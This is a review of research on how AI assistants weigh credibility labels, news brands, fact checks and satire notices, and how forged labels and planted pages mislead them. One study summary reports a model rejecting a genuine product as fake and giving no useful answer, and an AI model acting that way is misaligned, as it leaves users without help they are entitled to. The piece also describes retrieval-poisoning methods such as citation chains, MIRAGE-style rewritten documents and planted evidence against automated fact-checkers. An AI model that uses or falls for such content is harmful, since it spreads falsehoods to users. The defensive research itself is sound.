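Newer models have done well at ignoring an irrelevant label. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the United States and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Labels attributed the comments to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, and some participants saw no label. People had in fact written all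 the comments with help from AI.

The participants rated fallacious comments 3.35 on average when they were labeled "human", 2.53 when labeled "AI" and 2.40 when unlabeled. They rated sound comments about the same under every label. The models' ratings were much more stable and did not differ significantly between any two labels.

This is good evidence that the three models could resist an irrelevant label, but a model that ignored all labels would have done just as well. A reader can judge a comment's logic from the comment itself, but a model may be unable to tell whether a council notice is genuine without information that only the fact-checker has.

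### News brands

Brands had a much stronger effect on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) made screenshots of six ordinary news articles, changed only the newspaper's name or logo, and asked the model, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?"

They recorded the answer as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A score of 0 means the two answers are equally likely. For the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores ranged from +6.32 for *The New York Times*, a 99.8% chance of "yes", to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*, a 1% chance. The order was close to that of Media Bias/Fact Check, with a correlation of 0.88, but the comparison covered only eight outlets. One clear error was the *Daily Mail*, which scored +1.48, above the *Daily Mirror*, despite a low rating from Media Bias/Fact Check.

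Liao and Cao also wrote a well-sourced version of each article and a version with warning signs, such as anonymous sources and sensational language. The suspicious version scored +1.58 under a reputable masthead, an 83% chance of "yes", while the well-sourced version scored −1.00, or 27%, under a disreputable one. They calculated that the outlet counted 1.8 times as much as the evidence. This ratio ranged from 0.44 to 3.44 across the seven models and was above 1 in five of them. In four of the models, a web address alone outweighed the evidence.

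Liao and Cao's conclusion that the models give more weight to the outlet's name than to the evidence is too strong, because they asked about the source rather than the article. *The New York Times* is still a credible newspaper if it publishes one badly sourced story. When they asked whether the article cited specific sources or records, Qwen's answers depended on the content and hardly at all on the outlet's name. Telling Qwen to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet also reduced the name's influence by 89%.

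In the same study, Liao and Cao ran a smaller test that more closely resembles credibility labelling. They put a text label in the image that contradicted the impression given by the page's design. The design outweighed the label in all six cases where the page looked like a serious broadsheet, but in only two of 12 where it looked like a tabloid. These are too few cases to establish a pattern, but they raise the possibility that models overlook warnings on respectable-looking pages, where readers need them most.

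### Models as site raters

Models can also rate websites themselves. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites, asked whether each site was reliable, and compared the answers with NewsGuard's ratings.

The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites but did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini called 32% of the reliable sites unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Even if GPT-4o mini had caught 97% of the unreliable sites, its "unreliable" label would have had a likelihood ratio of only about 3 (0.97 / 0.32), and that assumes NewsGuard is always right.

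The models showed a similar pattern of agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check on the 916 sites it had also rated. They often matched more than 90% of its ratings at the extremes, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick classified about three-quarters of its "medium" sites as unreliable. Like human fact-checkers, the models were least consistent in the middle of the scale.

Among sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models misjudged right-leaning ones most often. Loru and colleagues attribute this to training data in which extremist language and misinformation often occur together, rather than to a partisan preference.

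Most of this performance didn't depend on reading the homepage. Loru and colleagues scored the models with F1, a measure that accounts for both missed sites and false alarms. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the web address, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. The models had evidently learned many sites' reputations during training.

This creates a risk of double counting when retrieved content includes a site rating. Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its ratings, so a model may well have learned from them in training. A rating in the prompt would then partly repeat information already reflected in the model's initial estimate. The rating would add more for a site that appeared last month, because the model would not have learned about the site's reputation.

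### Warnings

General warnings have helped some models much more than others. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, gave models questions they could answer correctly unaided, each with a passage supporting a wrong answer, and measured how often the models switched to that answer. They then added a warning to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, telling it to "choose the option based on your own knowledge" if the document seemed wrong.

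On one set of questions, the warning reduced GPT-4o's rate of switching by 69% and GPT-4o mini's by 20%. (Han and colleagues call these percentage points, but the formula in their appendix gives a relative change.) Four small open-weight models hardly improved. Han and colleagues suggest that the OpenAI models follow system prompts more strictly.

The models' own knowledge was correct in every case by design. Assistants search the web mostly for questions where their knowledge is missing or out of date, and the same instruction could make their answers to those questions worse.

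In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about particular documents. They had GPT-4.1 invent 4,800 false claims, write supporting evidence, and revise that evidence over several rounds to make it harder to disprove. Other models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. In the protected version of the test, an "analyst" model first read the evidence and wrote a short description of its deceptive intent, which the researchers placed before the evidence. The description was positioned like a credibility label, but a model wrote it and no issuer vouched for it.

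The table shows GPT-5's average belief in the false claims. The hard claims stayed close to a real news story and distorted it subtly.

| What GPT-5 saw | Easy claims | Medium claims | Hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| With false evidence | 2.86 | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| With evidence and a warning by GPT-4.1 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 2.81 |
| With evidence and a warning by GPT-5 | 2.24 | 3.06 | 3.37 |
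| With evidence and a warning by Qwen2.5-72B | 2.61 | 3.29 | 3.51 |

Every warning reduced belief, but none brought it back to its original level. Across four models, the average reduction ranged from 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the model and who wrote the warning. GPT-4.1's warnings worked best, perhaps because it had also written the evidence, which a defender would rarely have done.

Wan and colleagues argue that the intent behind evidence is easy to recognise even when the evidence is hard to disprove. As support, they report that GPT-5 classified about 99% of the false evidence as supporting its claim. But honest evidence also supports its claim, so this doesn't establish that a model can recognise deception. The main results cover only false claims, so putting a warning in front of every document would have looked just as successful. Neither this study nor Han and colleagues' measures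 over-rejection, where a warning makes a model discount accurate content.

### Satire

In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews advised people to eat at least one small rock a day. The advice came from an article in *The Onion*, which a geology software company had republished on its own website. As with the Cwmbran roundabout story, a label on the original article might not have helped. The system behind that answer is long out of date.

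Later tests suggest the problem continued after that incident. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, states that web-browsing assistants commonly confuse reliable information with jokes or rumours. The AI note writer that Li and Bakker ran on X until January 2026 also sometimes took jokes literally.

In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions based partly on stories from satirical sites in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the National Rally won the elections. In the example of a bad answer, the model named Italy and cited *Le Monde*. Instructions to answer briefly, which leave little room to explain that a premise is a joke, significantly weakened resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%.

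The models in that test were given no web page, so it measured what they had learned in training. Gupta and colleagues did supply the articles, but they asked for an explanation of the satire, which revealed that the articles were satirical. No test seems to give a model the same satirical page with and without its tag, so it is unknown how much the word "satire" above the story about £200 barbecue fines would change an answer.

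### Chatbots before and after a fact check

The best evidence on how a real fact check affects deployed models comes from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, which published its results in August 2026. Starting in February, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their article on it, and again afterwards.

Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the first five months. In one, a model described a fake council poster as official. The published list has 33 entries from before the relevant fact check was published and six from afterwards, although an entry often covers several models. All the models that had treated a fake photograph of a broken Ryanair window as real answered correctly once the fact check was online. Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact in correct answers about a fake image of burning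 ambulances and a false claim that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons.

Five of the six later entries were errors that persisted. Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, while a third Gemini model and Grok used the fact check and answered correctly. The sixth entry was a new error, in which Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

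These results suggest that models often accept a fact-checker's conclusion when they find it, but Full Fact doesn't report the total number of questions, so we can't tell how often. Answers may also have changed because other news coverage appeared in the meantime, or because a model can answer the same question differently on different days. When an error persisted, the model may have read the fact check and rejected it, or never found it. Full Fact was also testing the influence of its own work.

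OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had supplied links to posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact contacted it, when many of the fact checks were already online, so the result is weak evidence of how Gemini would have answered before they were published.

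### Chatbots compared with search engines

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a more favourable result for chatbots. NPR, the American broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard, which sells ratings and so has a commercial interest in the subject. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and the fact checks used as the answer key. Researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six leading chatbots with web access.

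On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge a story at all less often than ordinary search results did, even though NPR passed a page of search results if it included a single relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's usually failed. Given Le Jeune and colleagues' findings, brevity may be part of the reason the summaries did worse, but NPR did not test that.

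Google objected that such questions are rare and that some of the "failed" answers included useful context. The stories were all false, as in the studies of warnings, so the test could not show whether chatbots also reject true reports from the same countries.

Some answers did assess the source. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. But chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines listed them. Such sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. These sites may have misled Claude, or there may have been little else to find on those subjects. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whom NPR quotes, found that AI tools make more errors where reliable sources are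 scarce.

A false source name can also mislead a chatbot. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports an earlier NewsGuard audit in which chatbots confused established publications with Russian imitations. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published the story, which came from a video imitating it. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

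## Forged labels and how to check who issued them

A web page can borrow a fact-checker's name as easily as the video that imitated *Le Point* borrowed the magazine's. Whoever publishes a page controls its text, code and images, so if it includes the line "Fact-checked: true", a reader can be sure only that the publisher put it there. A model should treat the line as the publisher's claim about a fact-checker's verdict until the fact-checker's own records confirm it.

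### Forms of forgery

The easiest way to forge a label is to type it into the page. Someone who wants people to believe in the barbecue ban could publish an article about it and write "Verified" and the name of a real fact-checker under the headline. All six assistants in Writesonic's test could read ordinary visible text, but text extraction often misses a platform's genuine warning, which a script may add as the page loads. Extracted text is therefore more likely to include this kind of forgery than a real label.

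A forger can also write false ClaimReview code. Google's guide tells site owners to put the code in their own pages, by hand or with a Google tool, so the claim and rating fields contain whatever the owner types. When Google still displayed these fact checks, its conditions included having several pages with the code and making the code match the text, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Fact Check Guidelines* (2020). A forger who writes both the code and the text can easily make them match.

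Most assistants seem to ignore ClaimReview code, so false ClaimReview is probably a bigger danger to databases than to live answers. Apps and social media platforms also use the code to find fact checks, according to Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025). A database that accepted it from any site could therefore spread a forged verdict widely.

A third method is to imitate a fact-checker. On 19 November 2019, as the Conservative leader Boris Johnson and the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn began a debate on British television, the Conservative Party's press office renamed its Twitter account "factcheckUK". DW's *Twitter criticizes Tories for 'fact-check' rebrand* (2019) reports that the account, which had nearly 76,000 followers, changed its picture to a white tick on a purple background and posted graphics that labelled Johnson's statements "true" and criticised Corbyn's.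 The party restored the old name straight after the debate. Twitter threatened "decisive action" if it happened again, according to PoliticsHome's *Twitter warns Tories after they rebrand official account as 'FactcheckUK'* (2019).

The party imitated the general look of a fact-checker without using any real one's name, and Twitter's own label made the imitation more convincing. RTÉ noted that the account had a blue tick, which meant Twitter had verified it. The tick was genuine, but it confirmed only whose account it was, not that its owner was an independent fact-checker.

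The last method is to plant several pages that seem to agree. Stoner, a security blogger, invented a world championship for the card game 6 Nimmt! and claimed to have won it. Stoner registered a website for about $12, posted a press release there, and cited the website in a paragraph added to the game's Wikipedia article. The work took about 20 minutes, and several chatbots then named Stoner as champion. The Wikipedia paragraph only repeated the website's claim, though the two looked like separate sources.

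Stoner had deliberately picked a question nobody else had answered, and in such cases a single page can be enough. In *The AI Slop Loop*, the search consultant lilyraynyc describes posting an article in January 2026 about a Google update that never happened. Within 24 hours Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim, including a detail about leftover pizza. ChatGPT repeated it too, but with a caveat that it did not match Google's official announcements. A forged verdict on a new rumour would have the same advantage, because real fact-checkers may not have published anything yet.

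### Misleading content as a security problem

Security research on AI assistants has concentrated on hidden instructions, such as a command on a web page to send money to a stranger. Schlichtkrull argues that attackers don't need hidden instructions, because they can supply false or biased information that leads the model to a harmful conclusion. Schlichtkrull calls this an "attack by content".

The usual defences look for commands, so they miss forged verdicts, which contain none. Filtering by style is also unreliable, and Schlichtkrull cites research in which even human experts detected deception no better than chance. Developers can't solve the problem by making a model impossible to persuade, because searching would be pointless if the results could never change its answer.

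False information planted by an attacker differs from the ordinary accuracy problems that developers already measure, because the attacker picks the questions and adapts to the defences. A model with a low error rate on typical questions may still fail on the targeted ones. Some attackers already write mainly for machines. Schlichtkrull describes fake listings on online marketplaces that warn human buyers away and are meant to trick automated buyers.

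The best evidence for the argument comes from SearchGEO, a test in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026). Chen, Ren and colleagues asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which supplements help with type 2 diabetes. The models could search the web, but the researchers replaced either the first result or the first three with pages promoting an invented product or service. An attack succeeded if the model recommended that product or service, even with a caveat. They ran every question seven times per model, once under each of six kinds of attack and once with no attack, which made 308 cases per model.

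| What the researchers planted | Average success | Most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false statements | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search summary above a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page with forged signs of authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three different pages that seemed to agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An authoritative page, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

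Hidden instructions almost never worked. Rewriting them as false statements, still hidden, raised the success rate on Gemini 3 Flash from 2.3% to 18.2%. Overall success rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4 mini at 0.8%, so the choice of model mattered more than the type of attack or the subject. Without planted pages, no model recommended any of the invented products.

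These rates apply only once the attacker has got a page into the search results, which is often the hard part. SearchGEO forged signs of authority, such as academic credentials, rather than fact-check labels, and its rules prohibited imitating real institutions. A forged label that named a well-known fact-checker might persuade models more often, but it would also be easier to expose, because the assistant could look for the verdict on the fact-checker's site.

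### Repeated and distinct sources

Chen, Ren and colleagues also tested whether more planted results made an attack stronger, though only on Gemini 3 Flash. One, two or three copies of the same authoritative page had about the same effect. With pages from apparently different sources, the success rate rose from 39% for one page to 55% for two and 77% for three. Placing the planted pages at the top, middle or bottom of the results made no significant difference.

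In the experiments by Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, repeating a table was enough to reverse a model's preference. Differences between the two tests may explain this. Schuster and colleagues' smaller models had to choose between two equally plausible facts without reasoning step by step, so they had little besides repetition to base the choice on. Gemini could search again, also saw genuine results and did not have to recommend the planted product. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation is only a guess.

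In SearchGEO, Gemini apparently discounted exact copies but gave extra weight to new names and formats, which an attacker can easily invent. This does not mean that Gemini could recognise independent evidence, because the same researchers had produced all three of the different pages. Three forged verdicts from three invented fact-checkers might therefore work better than one verdict repeated three times.

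### Robustness and over-rejection

A smaller test by Chen, Ren and colleagues showed that caution can have a downside, even though Claude Sonnet's score of 0% looks ideal. They asked Claude and GPT-5.4 mini to recommend add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, a real AI agent that can carry out tasks on a user's computer. The ten scenarios involved high-stakes jobs such as booking travel and running payroll.

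| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine results: rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genuine results: gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Planted results: recommended the invented skill | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 mini had resisted almost every attack in the main test, but here it accepted every invented skill and gave the command to install it. Claude resisted the attacks but also rejected the real product, OpenClaw. It stopped doing so when the researchers replaced four of the tasks with harmless versions, such as reporting flight prices instead of booking flights, but it still usually failed to give a useful answer. Claude also made no false rejections in 11 checks on other software, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw.

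The two models seem to have resisted the main attacks for different reasons. Claude often identified the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4 mini searched less, averaging 1.4 searches per question, and the researchers think it relied more on information from its training. Relying on training would protect a model from a forged verdict, but it could also lead the model to ignore a genuine one.

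### MIRAGE and the live test on GPT-5

*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a different attack, in which a program rewrites a genuine document around false facts and keeps revising it until other models rate it relevant and convincing. In one test on biomedical questions, the search system retrieved the false document for 76% of the questions. When it did, GPT-4o mini gave the false answer 78% of the time. With five correct documents in the collection instead of one, that rate fell only to 63%.

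Filters did little to stop MIRAGE. When asked to pick out the planted documents, GPT-4o mini caught all of those from two cruder methods that produce garbled text, but only 2.6% of MIRAGE's. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model and a newer one might do better, but a well-written forgery has few flaws in its prose for any model to find.

The researchers then tried the method on GPT-5 Thinking. They set up Global Policy Wire, a website that looked like a specialist news outlet, and added its address to the pages the model could consult. For a question about American sanctions, the site had an article that gave the wrong legal basis. GPT-5 included the false detail in its answer and cited the site alongside reputable sources, although it also had access to the Treasury's own page.

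In the other case, Reuters had reported that a plane crash in Pennsylvania injured five passengers. The planted article said that nobody on board was hurt but two pedestrians were, and cited a nonexistent Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) press release. GPT-5 identified the contradiction but favored the planted version because that version cited official sources, and suggested that the Reuters report might reflect early, changing accounts.

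Two examples are too few to show how often this happens, and the researchers skipped the step of getting the site to rank in a search engine. GPT-5 is also no longer a current model. But the plane crash test is the closest of these to a forged label, because the article relied on an issuer's authority by citing a document the issuer never published.

An attacker can also imitate a correction. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, planted single pages that acknowledged the accepted answer, described invented discoveries that had overturned it, and listed several authorities that supposedly agreed on a new one. These pages succeeded 61% to 91% of the time on four small open-weight models. The document collections were small, with as few as 115 genuine passages, so the planted pages had little competition. Even so, the result suggests that telling a model to prefer the most recent verdict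 is risky, because a forger can write a later date.

### Warning the model

The simplest defence is to tell the model to be careful. Chen, Ren and colleagues gave three of the more vulnerable models a prompt with a ranking of types of evidence and instructions to check that domains were authentic and to require two or three independent sources for a claim.

| Model | All attacks: before | All attacks: after | Citation chain: before | Citation chain: after |
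|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 61.4% | 45.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

The warning helped all three models overall, but it did not protect Gemini from the citation chain. That attack supplies three apparently separate sources, so it can satisfy a rule that requires three sources. Having a model review its own answer is also unlikely to be enough. On the consumer technology questions, models gave their own compromised answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1, while a separate model gave the same answers 0.30.

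Chen, Ren and colleagues conclude that developers should design the system itself to check the origin and independence of sources. The most useful way to check a credibility label is to confirm it with the issuer.

### Looking up the verdict at its issuer

In the plane crash case, GPT-5 could have searched the FAA's website for the press release. An assistant can check a label the same way, by looking for the verdict at an address it already knows belongs to the named issuer. It should not rely on a link in the page, because the forger controls the link too. This check exposes invented verdicts, forged ClaimReview code and real verdicts that someone has changed from "false" to "true".

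A failed search for a verdict is harder to interpret than a successful one, because a search can miss genuine verdicts. Suppose 100 pages display verdicts in one fact-checker's name, of which 80 are genuine and 20 forged. If a search of the fact-checker's site finds 90% of the genuine verdicts, 28 labels remain unconfirmed, and eight of them (29%) are genuine. If the search finds only 60%, 52 labels remain unconfirmed, and 32 of them (62%) are genuine. An assistant that can't find a verdict should therefore write that it could not confirm it, and call the label a forgery only if the issuer denies the verdict or has published a different one.

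Some labels are hard to look up. A site rating may be available only to subscribers, and X may have withdrawn a Community Note after someone copied it. A lookup also can't show that a genuine verdict is wrong.

Products already do parts of this. In Full Fact's tests, Grok and some Gemini models found and cited the charity's articles, although they were answering a question rather than checking a label. lilyraynyc observed behaviour closer to this check in GPT-5.4, a model for paying ChatGPT users. Asked about a Google update, it added the names of two recognised experts to its searches and restricted some searches to specific sites, including one expert's own. Searching Google's Fact Check Explorer would be quicker than searching each fact-checker's site, but the assistant would still have to confirm who had published each entry.

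### Checking the issuer against a register

A lookup works only if the assistant has the issuer's real address. The International Fact-Checking Network publishes a list of organisations that have signed its code of principles, and a program could compare a site's domain with that list. It would need to match the whole domain, because an imitation may differ from the original by one letter.

This check would have caught factcheckUK, which was not on any such list. Full Fact did something similar by hand that evening. In a tweet that RTÉ quoted, it warned people not to mistake the account for an independent service and named three real ones, including itself.

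A register does not help detect a forged label that uses a listed fact-checker's name. It also leaves out honest fact-checkers who have not joined, so a missing name is a reason to check further, not to reject the label. The register has to stay current because, if a fact-checking project closes and lets its domain lapse, a stranger can buy an address that old copies still list as trustworthy.

NewsGuard's chatbot applies a stricter version of this idea by answering only from sources on the company's own list. This excludes imitation sites, but it also excludes every honest site that NewsGuard has not rated. No large general-purpose assistant seems to have documented that it checks fact-checkers' domains against a register.

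### Matching the claim and the date

A forger can pass both of those checks by attaching a real verdict to a report it doesn't cover. For example, a fact-checker might correctly rate the claim that the council has voted for a barbecue ban "false" before the council votes for one. Someone who wants to discredit the report of the vote could then post it with a link to the old verdict. The issuer is on the register and the verdict is on its site, but the verdict predates the vote and doesn't apply to the report.

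To catch this, the assistant has to compare the exact claim and date in the fact-checker's article with those in the user's question. The mismatched pairs in Lee and colleagues' comparison of Snopes and PolitiFact showed that similar wording is not enough. Meta's software already matches verdicts to copies of a post on a large scale. Matching does not catch a forger who invents a verdict to fit the claim, so the assistant has to do the lookup first.

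### Tracing agreement to its source

None of these checks addresses planted pages that support one another without any label. When the pages form a citation chain, the assistant can trace each citation back to the first page and count that page and everything that depends on it as one source. Stoner suggests other warning signs, such as similar phrasing on different sites or a recent Wikipedia edit whose only citation is to a newly registered domain. Both signs appeared in the 6 Nimmt! hoax.

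The three agreeing pages in SearchGEO would be harder to trace, because they did not cite one another. An assistant could require at least one source that had a reputation before the question arose. This rule would block invented experts, but also the first accurate report from a new local website or a genuine charity set up after an earthquake.

### Signed labels

Digital signatures would let a program confirm a label without searching the issuer's site. A possible model is content credentials, an open standard for recording where images and other files came from. A fact-checker would write a record containing the claim, the verdict, the date and the address of the page that the verdict covers, then sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the fact-checker had signed that record. The signature would become invalid if someone changed the verdict from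 "false" to "true". It would stay valid if someone copied the record to another page, but a program could detect the copy because the address in the record would not match the new page's address.

A language model can't check a signature just by reading it, so the program that fetches the page would have to check it before extracting the text. The program could then pass the model a statement, such as "signature confirmed", through a channel that the page's author can't write to. Otherwise a forger could type those words into the article.

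A signature, like Twitter's blue tick, confirms who issued something, not whether they deserve trust. The Conservative Party could have signed every factcheckUK post. The assistant would therefore still need a register of the keys that belong to recognised fact-checkers. It would also need a way to check whether a verdict has been withdrawn, because a signature on PolitiFact's withdrawn article about the origin of Covid-19 would still be valid.

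No fact-checker appears to publish signed verdicts yet, and no large assistant appears to look for them. Until most issuers sign their labels, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a label is forged. ClaimReview would be a natural place to put the signatures, but fact-checkers have little reason to do the extra work unless an AI company commits to checking the signatures.

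## Labels that mark true content as false or false content as safe

A lookup or a signature can prove that an organisation issued a verdict, but the verdict may still be the opposite of the truth. Some of these *inverted labels* are honest mistakes, while others come from issuers who want people, and now language models, to believe something false.

Suppose a town council votes to ban garden barbecues, and a newspaper reports the vote. The council's supporters run a site called Town Fact Check, which labels the report "fake". A model that trusts the label will discard accurate news. Now suppose there was no vote, and someone publishes a false report of one with "verified" at the top or "satire" at the bottom. Either label makes the false report less likely to be corrected. Confirming who issued the label doesn't expose either trick, because Town Fact Check did issue its verdict and the hoaxer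 did write the satire notice.

### State-aligned fact-checkers

Russia has the best-documented examples. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) describes War on Fakes as a state-backed project that, with related Telegram channels, borrows the language of fact-checking. It endorses claims that fit the official account and dismisses opposing ones as manipulation, so it can label false claims as true and true claims as false. During the pandemic, another state-sponsored project, Coronafake, had users collect news reports that contradicted official statements, including casualty figures, and apparently treated those reports as fake because they disagreed with the government.

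The Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN) is more ambitious. Organisations linked to the Kremlin announced it on 20 November 2024, according to EDMO's *Putin's new plan to undermine fact-checking*. Russia's foreign ministry unveiled it in April 2025, when its spokeswoman Maria Zakharova accused Western fact-checkers of "biased pseudo-fact-checking", DW reported. According to J-Wire's *The 'fact check' network waging a war on truth* (2025), the state news agency TASS launched it. Experts told J-Wire that the site deliberately mirrors the International Fact-Checking Network, which then had 179 active members.

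The GFCN publishes under its own name, without forging anyone's labels, and has its own code of standards. Rosauro, writing for the Brazilian fact-checker Lupa, contrasts that code with those of the International Fact-Checking Network and its European counterpart, which set out obligations for members. An assistant that checked only whether an issuer belonged to an international network with a code would accept the GFCN. A membership check works only if the developer has chosen a trustworthy register, and governments may influence that choice. Asmolov warns that state-controlled AI projects could build official narratives into fact-checking systems.

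Some labels that mark true content as false start from a correct observation. Asmolov cites fact-checkers associated with the Iranian regime who pointed to AI-altered photographs of protests as evidence that the protests were staged. A verdict of "manipulated image" would have been accurate, but it would not follow that the protests were staged.

### Whether chatbots cite them

No published test appears to show a chatbot citing War on Fakes or the GFCN. This is only weak evidence that chatbots avoid citing them, because the available tests mostly checked for other Russian sources.

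The closest case concerns the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary company. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that the British think tank Demos asked five models questions based on 50 narratives from the group's articles, in English, French and German. All five models cited the group favourably at least once. In 16.6% of answers, the model endorsed the group's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user that a sanctioned organisation was behind the claims, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

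Ordinary users probably see fewer such answers. The study took its questions straight from the group's propaganda, and OpenAI objected that it used a retired model available only to developers. Still, the group's success is relevant to pseudo fact-checkers, because both depend on looking like a respectable kind of organisation.

Two earlier audits used the chatbots' public versions or ordinary accounts. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) collected 416 answers from four chatbots to questions about known Kremlin falsehoods. Only 5% supported the falsehood. The Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, was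 cited in 34 answers. Of these, 30 did not use the link to support the false claim, but only one of the 30 explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

Nearly all the Pravda citations came in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame a shortage of good sources more than deliberate manipulation. A pseudo fact-checker could benefit from the same shortage, because its verdict on an obscure claim may be the only one an assistant finds. Full Fact saw chatbots correct themselves days later and cite its articles, so a wrong verdict could presumably change answers too.

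### False satire notices

A satire notice can protect a hoax because platforms and readers tend to treat jokes more leniently than lies. The American site Real Raw News published invented stories, written like ordinary news reports, about the military executing public figures at Guantánamo Bay. Elsewhere on the site was a notice that it contained humour, parody and satire. Such a notice is easy to add, though it is unclear how many publishers do so to avoid moderation.

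The writer's intention matters to a platform because it has to decide whether to restrict a post. An assistant mainly has to decide whether the claim is true, so it should treat a satire notice as a reason to think the claim is false. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An automated fact-checker can reject the claim by tracing it to Scoopertino, a site that publishes fictional stories about Apple. The fact-checker would reach the same verdict if Scoopertino's writers had meant to deceive people.

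A false satire notice therefore does most of its harm by helping a hoax avoid correction. A program that looks for falsehoods may skip anything tagged as satire, so the hoax never gets a "false" verdict. Other sites may then copy the text without the notice, as happened with the story about Cwmbran's roundabouts.

A satire tag is also dangerous on accurate content. Someone who wanted to suppress the newspaper's report of the barbecue vote could label it satire instead of fake. A model that believed either label would discard the report, but it might be less likely to look for evidence against the satire label.

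### Planted evidence against automated fact-checkers

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, studied a related attack on automated fact-checkers, which search for evidence and then rule on a claim. They added false passages to the collections that these systems search. They tested 400 claims about general knowledge, science, climate change and health, half of them true and half false. Without the planted passages, GPT-4o had judged every claim correctly.

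With five planted passages per claim, 11 models gave the attacker's intended verdict an average of 86% of the time when they retrieved five passages. The average fell to 75% when they retrieved ten, at least half of which were genuine. Some models might have misjudged some claims even without the planted passages, because the researchers had screened the claims only on GPT-4o. GPT-4o itself averaged 68% with ten passages.

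The attack succeeded much more often when GPT-4o was uncertain about a claim. In a separate test on general-knowledge claims, it succeeded on 52% of those that GPT-4o had judged correctly both with and without a search, and on 98% of those for which GPT-4o had found too little evidence both times. A new rumour is likely to be in the second group.

He and colleagues attacked two more elaborate systems, DEFAME and InFact, which break a claim into smaller questions and investigate each one. They used claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and tested each system only on claims it had originally judged correctly. One attack used false evidence tailored to the claim. A much cruder attack used bare assertions that called a true claim "false" or "misinformation", or repeated a false claim. The table shows how often each attack reversed the verdict.

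| Planted text, as a share of the genuine evidence | DEFAME | InFact |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertions, 1% | 17.8% | 14.6% |
| Bare assertions, 8% | 18.2% | 16.4% |
| Tailored evidence, 1% | 42.4% | 46.0% |
| Tailored evidence, 8% | 63.6% | 59.9% |

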